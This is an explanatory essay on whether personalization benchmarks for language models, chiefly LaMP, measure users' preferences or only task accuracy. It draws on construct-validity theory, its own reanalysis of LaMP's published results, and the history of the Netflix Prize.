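# Do personalization benchmarks measure preference alignment or just task accuracy?

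## What these benchmarks claim to measure, and how such a claim is tested

Personalizing a language model means adapting its output to the individual user. The model may draw on the user's earlier conversations, reviews or articles the user has written, or a list of likes and dislikes. Researchers call this material the user's history, or profile. A personalization benchmark pairs a dataset with a scoring rule and is meant to measure how well a model adapts to a user. *HyperTrace* (2026), a paper on personalizing a model during use, lists benchmarks for classification, retrieval, recommendation, text generation, conversational memory and changing user profiles. A high score on one of them may mean that the model serves its users' preferences, or only that it is good at the underlying task.

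A model can sometimes predict a customer's star rating correctly without knowing anything about the customer. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore et al., 2023) gives a model the text of a product review, along with some of the customer's earlier reviews and ratings, and asks how many stars, from one to five, the customer gave the product. Suppose the review complains that the strap broke in two days and the seller never replied, and the model correctly answers one star. The earlier reviews may have helped, but a stranger would have answered one star too. Now suppose the whole review is "Does the job." Some people give five stars to anything that does the job and others give three, so the earlier reviews could determine the right answer, but *LaMP* includes both kinds of review in the same average.

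A small model that Salemi and colleagues trained without any history was off by 0.275 stars on average, and their best version with history was off by 0.236. Nearly all of the accuracy therefore comes from reading the review, and knowing the customer reduces the remaining error by 14 percent. A good score doesn't show that a model has learned anybody's preferences, though the rating itself may well reflect "subjective preferences rather than objective quality", as *PRISP* (2026), a paper on a privacy-preserving method of personalization, describes it.

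Predicting a rating without seeing the review that accompanies it is a different task. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2025) tested eight language models on this task, giving them a description of the item and five of the user's past ratings, with or without the reviews behind those ratings. Adding the past reviews improved the ranking of ratings for every model on every dataset. For films, OpenAI's o3 made smaller errors than a simple rule that repeats the user's average rating. For books and recipes, the models did worse than that rule, most likely because the ratings in both datasets cluster near the top of the scale. The rule uses only how high the user tends to rate, so a score can depend on who the user is and still have little to do with which items they would choose.

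### Preference and task accuracy

A user's preference is how that user ranks the possible responses to a prompt. If Ana asks how to fix a leaking tap, she might prefer a five-step list to an essay on plumbing, while her neighbour may prefer the essay. Preference alignment is how often a particular user u would choose the model's response y over an alternative y′, a choice written as y ≻ᵤ y′. Without the subscript u, the notation describes general quality, which is the tendency of most people to choose one response over another.

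Nobody can observe a ranking over all possible responses, so benchmark designers rely on indirect signals of it. *HyperTrace* lists task labels, selected candidates, reference responses, and the scores that reward models assign to responses to predict how much people will like them. The human evidence behind these signals comes in several forms, which can conflict.

Stated preferences are what people say they want, such as short answers or no meat. They are direct and easy to collect, but people state them in general terms, leave much out, and may not mean them to cover the case at hand. Choices are what people pick when they see two or more responses side by side. They come closest to the definition, but they cover only the options shown, and a hurried user may choose by length or formatting. Past behaviour includes the tags, ratings, titles and posts that people created before any language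 model was involved. It is plentiful, but most of it served other purposes. A researcher titling a paper, for example, thinks about referees, co-authors and the conventions of the field, and might welcome a better title from a model. Later satisfaction is how a person judges a response after acting on it. It can differ from the initial choice, as when someone picks a recipe for its attractive description and then dislikes the meal.

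Ryu and Yanaka give a small example of stated preferences differing from past behaviour. General self-descriptions, such as "I like action movies", helped the models predict ratings less than reviews of particular items did. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because language models wrote the self-descriptions by summarizing the reviews, which may be why the self-descriptions helped less.

Task accuracy is the degree to which a model's output matches a recorded label or reference text, whatever the reason for the match. Say a dataset has N items, each with an input xᵢ, a user history Pᵢ and a recorded output yᵢ, and write f(xᵢ, Pᵢ) for what the model produces. Then

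task accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ s( f(xᵢ, Pᵢ), yᵢ )

where s is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With star ratings s is usually a distance, so that lower is better. With free text it is often ROUGE, a score for how many words or word sequences the generated text shares with a reference text. The user enters this formula only through Pᵢ, and a model whose output never varies with Pᵢ can still get a perfect score if xᵢ is enough to fix yᵢ. No alternative response y′ appears at all. *PREF* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring without reference texts, makes the complaint about ROUGE and its relatives in particular: they are insensitive to who the answer is for. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) puts LaMP as a whole under the heading of task accuracy.

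The two quantities can coincide, however. If yᵢ is the response the user chose from several, and the prompt alone doesn't determine the choice, then a model that consistently predicts yᵢ has learned something about the user's ranking. A critic of a benchmark therefore has to show more than that its score is an accuracy. The source of the labels and other possible explanations for the matches also matter.

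### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with their tests seventy years ago. They can't observe anxiety directly, and no single behaviour shows conclusively who is anxious. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls this kind of attribute a "construct", which psychologists postulate to explain test performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures.

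Their illustration uses an imaginary test X, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation can be used to predict sweating without deciding what X measures. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, others could argue that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat over a failed exam. The investigator therefore looks for further results that would distinguish the two interpretations. X correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, .55 with how badly a student's thinking suffers under painful electric shocks, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. It hardly correlates with social class or vocational aim, though a measure of ambition should. These results fit the anxiety interpretation better than the ambition one.

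Claims about personalization follow the same pattern. A model matches the labels, and someone concludes that it serves the user's preferences. But the model may match the labels because it is good at reading reviews, knows the topic, or writes well for anybody.

Cronbach and Meehl mention a test similar to a personalization benchmark. Researchers of their day measured empathy by having a judge observe a person briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on attributes of the judge that affect how the judge sees anyone, so a high score was no evidence of insight into the particular person. For example, a judge who expects everyone to give the common answers will do well with most people.

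"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" treats validity as a matter of degree and gives a way to put rough limits on it. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent (.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36 percent (.60 squared), which puts that share between 36 and 84 percent. With the right correlations, the same method could give a range for a personalization benchmark.

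Another way to check a test's validity is to see whether coaching that raises a pupil's score also improves the pupil's schoolwork. If it does, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning at school, but if only the score rises, it has little. Developers routinely coach language models in a similar way by fine-tuning them on benchmark data. A personalization benchmark can therefore be checked by seeing whether users like a model's responses better after it has been trained on the benchmark.

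Researchers still disagree about what validity is. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. Borsboom requires that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence supports the inferences people draw from a score and the uses they make of it. Cronbach and Meehl define the construct by its place in a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observable behaviour, then test whether those relations hold. Freiesleben favours the network account for capabilities such as reasoning, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, which counts against Borsboom's account, and because Messick and Kane's account does little to define "reasoning".

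Personalization seems a somewhat easier case. There is little doubt that people have preferences, and an experimenter can intervene, for instance by swapping one user's history for another's to see whether the score falls. The swap tests whether the score depends on information about that particular user, which is part of what Borsboom's account requires, but it doesn't prove that preferences cause the score.

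### Agreeing with the right things

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a routine check. Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same thing. Discriminant evidence shows that a measure does not merely follow something else, such as general answer quality or topic knowledge. They wanted both because scores depend partly on the method used to measure a trait, so measures can agree because they share a method. For example, some raters are lenient about everything, and some students are good at multiple choice tests whatever the subject.

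A classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests, on names and faces, humour and recognizing mental states, correlated with one another at only .23 to .31. Each correlated at least as strongly, at .31 to .48, with the mental alertness subtest that used the same kind of task, so by these numbers social intelligence was not a separate ability.

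Measures of personalization can also fail to converge. *LikeBench* (Rahman and Sun, 2025) scored models on how accurately they remembered facts about a user and how likable the user found their responses. DeepSeek R1 had lower memory accuracy than Qwen3 (86 percent against 93) but scored 28 percent higher on likability. The likability scores came from a simulated user, and real people might have judged differently. Still, memory and likability are both called personalization, and they ranked these two models in opposite orders.

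An example with fifty models shows how the full check works. Each model has four scores, two for fit to the user and two for general answer quality. One score for each trait comes from a multiple-choice test and the other from the users' own ratings. In one test the model picks the response this user prefers, and in the other it picks the response most people would call better. Users rate how well the model's answer suited them and how good it is in general. The numbers below are invented. Those in parentheses are reliabilities, and the others are correlations across the fifty models.

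Invented correlations if the multiple-choice test of fit measures preference:

| | Fit, multiple choice | Quality, multiple choice | Fit, user's rating | Quality, user's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, multiple choice | (.85) | | | |
| Quality, multiple choice | .35 | (.88) | | |
| Fit, user's rating | .62 | .22 | (.80) | |
| Quality, user's rating | .20 | .65 | .40 | (.82) |

Invented correlations if it measures task accuracy:

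| | Fit, multiple choice | Quality, multiple choice | Fit, user's rating | Quality, user's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, multiple choice | (.85) | | | |
| Quality, multiple choice | .80 | (.88) | | |
| Fit, user's rating | .30 | .28 | (.80) | |
| Quality, user's rating | .58 | .63 | .40 | (.82) |

The multiple-choice test of fit is the benchmark being evaluated, so the relevant figures are in the first column of each table. In the preference table, the test correlates .62 with the users' own ratings of fit. This correlation meets three of Campbell and Fiske's conditions because it is well above zero, higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method (.20 and .22), and higher than those between scores that share only a method (.35 and .40). Their fourth condition, that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, can hardly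 be tested with only two traits.

In the task-accuracy table, the same multiple-choice test of fit correlates .80 with the multiple-choice test of quality and only .30 with the users' ratings of fit. The shared format explains part of the .80, but it can't explain the .58 correlation between the test of fit and the users' ratings of quality, which are meant to measure different traits and use different methods. This suggests that the test of fit mostly measures general quality. If the .58 had been .15, the .80 would have suggested that the test measures skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

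A developer who looked only at the .30 could report a positive correlation with user ratings, and with fifty models it would pass a conventional significance test. A good measure of preference will correlate somewhat with quality, because most people prefer correct answers to wrong ones. The problem in the second table is that the test correlates more strongly with quality than with fit.

### Reliability

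A correlation can also be low because one of the measures is noisy. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result on repetition. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum: reliability is agreement between very similar attempts to measure a trait, and validity is agreement between very different ones. For preferences, the plain way to estimate reliability is to show the same person the same responses again a week later. Noise of this kind sets a limit on correlations:

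observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

In the task-accuracy table, the test of fit correlates .30 with users' ratings of fit. The test has a reliability of .85 and the ratings have .80, so even a test that measured the right thing would correlate only about .82 with the ratings, the square root of .85 × .80. Correcting for this limit raises the observed .30 to a true correlation of about .36, so noise doesn't explain why the correlation is low. If the ratings had a reliability of only .25, the limit would be .46, and the same .30 would imply a fairly high true correlation of .65.

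The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent, but Campbell and Fiske warn that errors within a single method tend to be correlated. Averaging can also hide instability in individual rankings, which are what personalization is about. A model's mean rating over a thousand users can be very reliable even if each person's own ranking changes from day to day.

### What designers of benchmarks usually check

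*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected the final 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

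About 78 percent of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, which the reviewers say is often the case for alignment benchmarks. About 43 percent reused data from existing benchmarks. For scoring, 81 percent used exact matching at least in part and 41 percent used it alone, while 13 percent used human ratings. Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4 percent) offered some evidence for their benchmark's construct validity, though the reviewers were generous about what counted, accepting, for example, an author's suggestion that a design better captured what users intend. Around 35 percent compared their benchmark with others on similar phenomena, a necessary first step toward convergent evidence.

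The percentages are approximate. Most papers had one main reviewer, and on the 46 papers that two people coded separately, their chance-corrected agreement was moderate, at .52. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. It also covers language-model benchmarks in general, of which alignment made up 8.1 percent, so it can show which practices are common in the field but not whether a particular personalization benchmark is flawed.

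Bean and colleagues end with eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that phenomenon, sample items that represent the task, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for models that have seen the test items in training, use statistics, analyse the errors, and justify the claim that the benchmark is valid. As part of the recommendation on statistics, they advise that for subjective labels, benchmarks use metrics that keep the natural variation in people's answers and not rely on an exact match with a single answer. Personalization benchmarks partly avoid this problem because each label comes from one person, but that person's answers can still vary.

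The task-accuracy pattern also appears in real data. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's comparison to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They ranked the models on each benchmark and correlated the rankings. Rankings on safety benchmarks for the same concept often correlated only weakly, while rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, much as the invented test of fit correlates with quality. Desai and colleagues caution that weak correlations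 don't necessarily mean a benchmark is flawed, because two sound benchmarks may define a loose concept differently.

One of the reviewers of the 445 papers also tried to measure validity itself. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, from parsing logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. A standard factor analysis, which is used to find a few hidden abilities behind many scores, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance and tracked model size. Kearns's own statistical model lets size influence ability and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve. Its two largest factors account for 41 and 36 percent. The curve seems to be the main reason for the different split, since a version with the curve but without size divides the variance almost identically.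 Kearns's model predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting better on average than an earlier method did, but the difference was far from significant (p = .637).

The warning about size is the part most useful for personalization. If a larger model does better on a personalization benchmark, its general ability may fully explain the result. This is a fairly safe extrapolation, but still an extrapolation, because none of the 19 tasks concerned alignment or personalization.

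### Five questions for each benchmark

A claim that a personalization benchmark measures preference alignment has to stand up to five questions.

1. What does the label record? It may be a choice between responses, a stated wish, an old rating or title, or a later judgment. It helps to ask what the person was trying to do at the time.

2. Is the label repeatable? If the same person would give a different label next week, no model can match it consistently, and low agreement with other measures may be nobody's fault.

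3. Does the score need this user's history? The usual comparison is with a no-history baseline, a model that never sees any user history in training or testing. A wrong-user control, which supplies another person's history instead, is stricter. A benchmark that fails here is in serious trouble. One that passes may still be measuring something as thin as a person's generosity with stars.

4. Does the score agree with other measures of preference, and agree with them more than with measures of answer quality or topic knowledge?

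5. Does the score predict what the user chooses? For anxiety or reasoning, one more correlation with behaviour would be just another strand in the network. Preference alignment is about what a user would choose, so a good study of real choices should usually outweigh the other evidence. Such studies are expensive, and where nobody has run one the claim remains open.

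## LaMP: existing labels reused as personal preferences

The star-rating task is one of seven in LaMP (Language Model Personalization). When researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google released the benchmark in 2023, few public datasets could show whether a language model adapted to the person using it. The designers took existing datasets that linked texts to the people who had written or labelled them and turned each one into a prediction task, without asking any users what they preferred.

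### Inputs, targets and histories

Every item in LaMP has an input x, a target output y and a user profile Pᵤ. In the email task, x is the body of a message, y is the subject line the sender gave it, and Pᵤ contains the sender's other messages with their subject lines. Salemi and colleagues define the profile as past inputs and outputs "produced by or approved by the user". This definition equates writing something with approving of it, and most of the tasks depend on that assumption.

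The average history ranges from about 18 entries for tweets to 287 for news articles, often too much for the models of the time to process at once. A retrieval step therefore uses x as a search query to rank the entries in Pᵤ, and passes the top k to the language model along with x. The retriever BM25 ranks entries by the words they share with x, and Contriever ranks them by similarity in meaning. Salemi and colleagues also tried using the most recent entries and randomly chosen ones.

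LaMP splits its data in two ways. In the user-based split, nobody appears in both the training and the test data, so it tests how a model handles new users. In the time-based split, the model trains on people's earlier items and predicts their later ones, and the history it sees always predates the target. The history in the user-based split consists of the person's other items regardless of date, so a model may see emails that the sender wrote after the target email.

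LaMP scores the citation and film-tagging tasks by accuracy, and the rating task by average error in stars. It scores the four writing tasks with ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order.

### The seven tasks

The main experiments used FlanT5-base, a language model with 250 million parameters, which Salemi and colleagues fine-tuned separately for each task and condition. These are the results on the user-based split:

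| Task and measure | No history | One random entry from all users | One random entry from the user's own history | Best result with the user's history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.518 | 0.539 | 0.598 | 0.754 |
| Film tags, accuracy | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.642 |
| Product ratings, error in stars (lower is better) | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.284 | 0.236 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.186 |
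| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.450 |
| Email subjects, ROUGE-1 | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.587 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.528 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few thousandths may be chance.

In the citation task, the model gets a paper's title and two possible references, and must pick the one the author cited. The data come from a large database of scientific papers, limited to authors with at least 50 publications. For the wrong answer, Salemi and colleagues usually chose a paper that one of the author's co-authors had cited but the author hadn't. This is harder than choosing between two random papers, because co-authors tend to work in neighbouring fields. Without the author's history, the model did barely better than chance, so the score depends on that history.

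The history, though, probably supplies the author's research topic. Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, train a model to write a short description of each LaMP user. Their worked example describes a researcher in language processing and information retrieval. An AI judge then has to pick out that person's papers from a list that includes work on methane catalysis and evolutionary trees. The papers in LaMP's own pairs are closer in topic, but knowing the author's field would still help. People cite papers because the argument needs them, because a referee asked, or because a co-author added them. Knowing someone's field helps predict all of these citations, but it doesn't show which of two equally relevant papers the person would rather cite.

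The film tags come from MovieLens, a recommendation site whose users can attach labels to films. LaMP keeps only the 15 most common tags, such as "comedy", "based on a book" and "twist ending", and only the cases where a user gave a film a single tag. A tag records how someone described a film, not whether they liked it. Someone who tags a film "dystopia" may be collecting dystopias or avoiding them. The tags still contain something personal to learn, because people notice different things, and one viewer may tag a film "science fiction" where another tags it "twist ending".

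How much of the score reflects personal preference is harder to tell, because a weak no-history baseline can make history look much more useful than it is. On the user-based split, the best model with history scored 0.642, compared with 0.468 for the no-history baseline. But an appendix to the LaMP paper reports that a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, scored 0.609 from the film description alone, which reduces history's apparent advantage from 0.174 to 0.033. On the time-based split, the simple classifier scored 0.647 and the best model with history 0.661. The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in kind and the simple classifier might also have improved with history. That classifier also scored 0.836 on the user-based validation data, so far above its test score that something about the two sets or the training probably differed.

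Product ratings come from Amazon customers who had written at least 100 reviews. The review text already contains most of the sentiment, as in the example of the strap that broke in two days. Only the customer's past reviews that were similar to the current one reduced the error, while a randomly chosen one didn't help. Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that the task is somewhat artificial, since real reviews usually come with a star rating. Unlike most of LaMP's labels, though, a rating expresses how much somebody liked something.

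In the headline task, the users are Huffington Post journalists, and the model has to reproduce an article's headline from its text. Later descriptions sometimes get this wrong. *Reasoning Meets Personalization* (2025) describes the goal as headlines "tailored to a user's interests", as if the users were readers. Salemi and colleagues say that the task is about authors, and contrast it with a dataset built from the behaviour of Microsoft News readers. The headlines are a doubtful record even of authors' preferences, because editors often write or rewrite them and an outlet has a house style. The dataset has only the byline, and LaMP assigns an article with several authors to the first. One example in the LaMP paper is "The Best Cheap Wine: Two Buck Chuck vs Three Wishes". If that journalist wrote a series of such comparisons, the model could pick up the pattern from earlier headlines, whoever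 at the outlet came up with it.

Paper titles have a similar problem. The model reads an abstract and generates the title, with the author's other papers as history. LaMP's example of a target is "Attention is All You Need", which has eight authors, and the data doesn't record which of them wanted that title. Adding a random paper by the same author lowered ROUGE-1 slightly, from 0.418 to 0.409, while the best selection of papers raised it to 0.450. If authors had strong titling habits that held across topics, even a random paper should have helped a little.

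For the tweet task, Salemi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase real tweets and asked models to recover the originals. No editor or co-author is likely to have changed the original tweets, which makes them the purest record of personal wording in LaMP. But the paraphrase already shares many words with the original, so a model without the user's history scores 0.509, and adding the user's history raises that by at most 0.019. A model can also improve by learning how GPT-3.5 tends to reword tweets, which has nothing to do with the person who wrote them. For two larger models tested without fine-tuning, adding the user's tweets made the scores slightly worse, from 0.453 to 0.448 for FlanT5-XXL and from 0.399 to 0.390 for GPT-3.5.

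### The email subjects

The email task shows the largest relative improvement from user history. Its emails come from the Avocado collection, the archive of a defunct technology company. Researchers need a licence to use the collection, so language models are unlikely to have been trained on it.

Without history, the model's subject lines scored 0.379. Adding one random email from the histories of all users raised the score to 0.473, although it contained no information about the sender except by accident. The best version with the sender's own history reached 0.587. The share of the improvement that needed no knowledge of the sender is therefore

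(0.473 − 0.379) / (0.587 − 0.379) = 0.094 / 0.208 ≈ 45%

A random colleague's email shows the model what a subject line at this company looks like, but the model had already trained on 4,840 examples, so it isn't obvious why the email helps so much. Some of the difference may come from variation between training runs.

Almost all of the other 55 percent appeared only when BM25 chose the email from the sender's history that shared the most words with the new message, which gave 0.586 with a single email. A random email from the sender's history gave 0.486, only 0.013 more than one from the whole pool, so general familiarity with the sender adds little here too. Reply threads are a likely explanation. If Dana sends a message headed "Revised schedule for the Denver installation" and then writes three replies in the same thread, all four emails have the same subject line, and a model that finds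 one of them can copy it. Salemi and colleagues filtered out short emails and short subjects, but they don't mention removing replies.

The results on the time-based split fit this explanation. The history there contains only earlier messages, so the model can't find later replies in a thread, and the best score drops to 0.547. The score without history rises to 0.479, probably because the model has trained on earlier mail from the same senders. The random colleague's email accounts for 31 percent of the remaining improvement. By ROUGE-L, however, the same email lowers the score on this split from 0.463 to 0.452, so neither percentage is precise.

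Emails are the extreme case. The same calculation gives 9 percent for citations, 18 percent for headlines and 5 percent for tweets, and in the other three tasks a random entry from the pool made the results worse. By this crude test, the improvement on most of LaMP does depend on having the right person's history. Later experiments tightened the test by swapping whole histories between users. But the right history could still help just by letting the model copy from a thread or recognize a research field.

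### The case for predicting behaviour

Reusing existing labels has two advantages. First, the labels record what people did when they weren't performing for an experimenter, such as tagging a film or writing to a colleague. Several earlier datasets for personalized dialogue came from crowd workers, whom researchers paid to converse as invented characters. Second, fluent wording doesn't make a wrong tag count as correct, whereas an AI judge or a hurried reader might reward a fluent answer that has little to do with the user.

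The labels also vary between people. Salemi and colleagues cite research showing that people tag films and books idiosyncratically, and that social media writers have distinctive and consistent styles. If two people would tag the same film differently, a model that gives everyone the same answer must be wrong for at least one of them. A benchmark with a single best answer for everyone can't detect that error.

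Prediction is also an established way to test how well a system models a person. Researchers had long used citations to evaluate systems that recommend papers, and star ratings to evaluate those that recommend films. Economists similarly infer preferences from what people buy, because behaviour can reveal wishes that people don't or can't state. If a model given the history Pᵤ predicts y better than any model could from the input x alone, the history contains information about the person's behaviour that the input lacks. A model needs such information to serve the person's preferences, though it may need other things too.

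The best fine-tuned version with the user's history beat the model without it on all seven tasks, by a relative average of 23.5 percent. Adding history also improved larger models without fine-tuning, by an average of 12.2 percent. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, trained the retriever to choose more useful entries and reported improvements of 1.0 to 33.8 percent over a model without personalization, averaging 15.3 percent.

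This is a strong case that LaMP tests whether models can use personal information, but a weaker case that it measures preferences. The formal argument requires a comparison with the best possible prediction from x alone, and the film tags show how far a convenient baseline can fall short of that. Inferring preferences from behaviour also depends on how freely the person chose, and a tag is closer to a free choice than a headline or a paper title. Someone who writes vague subject lines in a hurry might welcome clear ones, just as a researcher might welcome a better title, but the clear ones would score lower on LaMP.

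Salemi and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They made the same complaint about ROUGE as *PREF* and called for new measures that reflect the user's preferences. Some later papers are less careful. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025), for instance, describes LaMP as a standardized way to assess how well models adapt to "user-specific preferences, linguistic styles, and behavioral traits".

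### LaMP in 2026

Three years after LaMP's release, many new methods are still tested on it. Ju and colleagues call it "the standard testbed" for personalization through prompts, and *PRISP* describes it as one of the most widely adopted benchmarks. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (Wang, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tests its method only on LaMP. All three papers leave out the email task, which isn't public and which had the largest relative improvement in the original LaMP paper.

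Wang and colleagues summarize each user's history as a set of numbers, group similar users together, and feed both to a frozen language model through small trained layers. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, is almost thirty times the size of the one Salemi and colleagues fine-tuned in 2023. Because the benchmark's organizers hold back the answers to the test items, Wang and colleagues report results on the validation data of the time-based split. The LaMP paper gives figures for the same split, which makes a revealing comparison possible, provided that the released data haven't changed much in between:

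| Task and measure | Wang and colleagues, no history and no training | Wang and colleagues, history and training | Salemi and colleagues, training but no history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, accuracy | 0.464 | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| Film tags, accuracy | 0.366 | 0.531 | 0.512 |
| Product ratings, error in stars (lower is better) | 0.498 | 0.260 | 0.278 |
| News headlines, ROUGE-1 | 0.145 | 0.193 | 0.164 |
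| Paper titles, ROUGE-1 | 0.441 | 0.516 | 0.462 |
| Tweets, ROUGE-1 | 0.448 | 0.535 | 0.462 |

The new method improves citation accuracy by 0.167 over the untrained model, but by only 0.002 over a much smaller 2023 model that was trained on the task without any information about the users. The pattern is similar but weaker for film tags and ratings. The untrained model has neither the user's history nor training on the task, so the gain over it can't separate learning about users from learning the task. The evidence is stronger for the writing tasks, where the method clearly beats both baselines. A fair test would train the same Qwen model in the same way without the history.

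An average over the tasks can hide the same problem. In *PRISP*'s main experiment, which gives each method little data, the average rises from 0.297 for the version without history to 0.378 for the new method, the highest of any method. About 60 percent of that improvement comes from film tags, where the version without history gets 8.4 percent right, little better than guessing among 15 tags. Adding a single retrieved entry from the user's history raises that to 33.3 percent, perhaps largely because it shows the model what an answer looks like. On titles and tweets, the new method scores lower than the version without history.

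### The precedent of recommender systems

Researchers who work on recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, have argued about the same kind of measure for decades. In 2006 Netflix, then mainly a service that posted DVDs to its customers, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict star ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own system did. The company released about 100 million ratings by some 480,000 users of 18,000 films, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012). Contestants had to minimize the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

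RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² )

Contestants had no review to read, unlike in LaMP's rating task, so they had to predict from other ratings how much a particular person would like a particular film. This is closer to preference than anything in LaMP. But according to *Big & Personal*, Amatriain's 2013 account from inside the company, Netflix wanted better recommendations, and rating error was "a proxy question that was easier to evaluate and quantify".

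The substitute was useful at first. The team that won the first annual Progress Prize reduced the error by 8.43 percent with a combination of 107 algorithms. Netflix adapted the two best, which together achieved an RMSE of 0.88, to its more than five billion ratings and was still using them in 2013. The team that won the grand prize in 2009 got the RMSE down to 0.8567 by blending hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the new methods and decided that the extra accuracy didn't justify the engineering work. By then, rating prediction was also no longer the company's main concern.

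Academic researchers had raised doubts before the contest began. McNee, Riedl and Konstan argued in *Being accurate is not enough* (2006) that the recommendations with the best accuracy scores are sometimes not the most useful. A system can score well by predicting that a fan of a film series will watch the next instalment, which the fan would have found anyway. Ziegler, McNee and colleagues had already found some experimental support in 2005. When they altered lists of recommendations to cover more of each user's interests, the lists became less accurate on average, but users were more satisfied with them.

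Netflix reached a similar view from its own data. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) explains that star ratings mattered so much in the DVD era partly because they were the main sign that a customer had watched a film. Once people streamed films, the company could see what they played, what they abandoned and which suggestions they ignored. It now judges a change to its recommendations by an A/B test, which randomly assigns members to different versions of the service, usually for two to six months, and compares how much they watch and how many cancel. The results can be counterintuitive, as when a list of titles similar to "House of Cards" that leaned towards popular titles did better than one that looked more relevant and included the original version of the series.

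Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also describe a quicker test that works much like LaMP. Engineers let an algorithm rank the catalogue using data up to two days ago, then check how highly it ranked the videos that members went on to play. Netflix relies heavily on this test to decide which ideas deserve an A/B test, but finds that it predicts A/B results less well than the company would like. Members could mostly play only what the old algorithm had shown them, so a new algorithm with very different suggestions scores low even if members would have loved them. In LaMP, a subject line that the sender would have preferred but didn't think of scores low for the same reason.

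A/B tests have their own weakness as evidence of preference, because the outcomes they measure, hours watched and subscriptions kept, are what a company earns money from. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that when a subscription is easy to cancel, these outcomes largely reflect the value members get. This is plausible for subscriptions kept but less so for hours watched.

The contest also treated people's ratings as more stable than they were. Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues called the resulting limit on accuracy a "magic barrier" in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*. In *I Like It... I Like It Not*, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) had people rate the same films more than once and found an RMSE of between 0.557 and 0.8156 between the same person's ratings. The upper figure is close to the winning RMSE of 0.8567, and Amatriain later suggested that the barrier might explain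 why the last improvements took so much effort.

That may overstate how close the contestants came. Suppose each rating is a stable opinion plus a random error of typical size σ. Two ratings of the same film both contain an error, so they differ by about √2 × σ, while a perfect prediction of the stable opinion would miss by only σ. Dividing the two measured figures by √2 gives a barrier between 0.39 and 0.58, well below the winning score. This assumes the errors are independent. If people remembered their first rating and repeated it, the true barrier would be higher.

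The system can also shift the ratings. *Is seeing believing?* (2003) reports an experiment on MovieLens, the site that later supplied LaMP's film tags, in which users tended to rate films closer to the predictions the site showed them, whether or not those predictions were accurate. An algorithm trained on such ratings therefore partly learns the behaviour of the algorithm that made the predictions.

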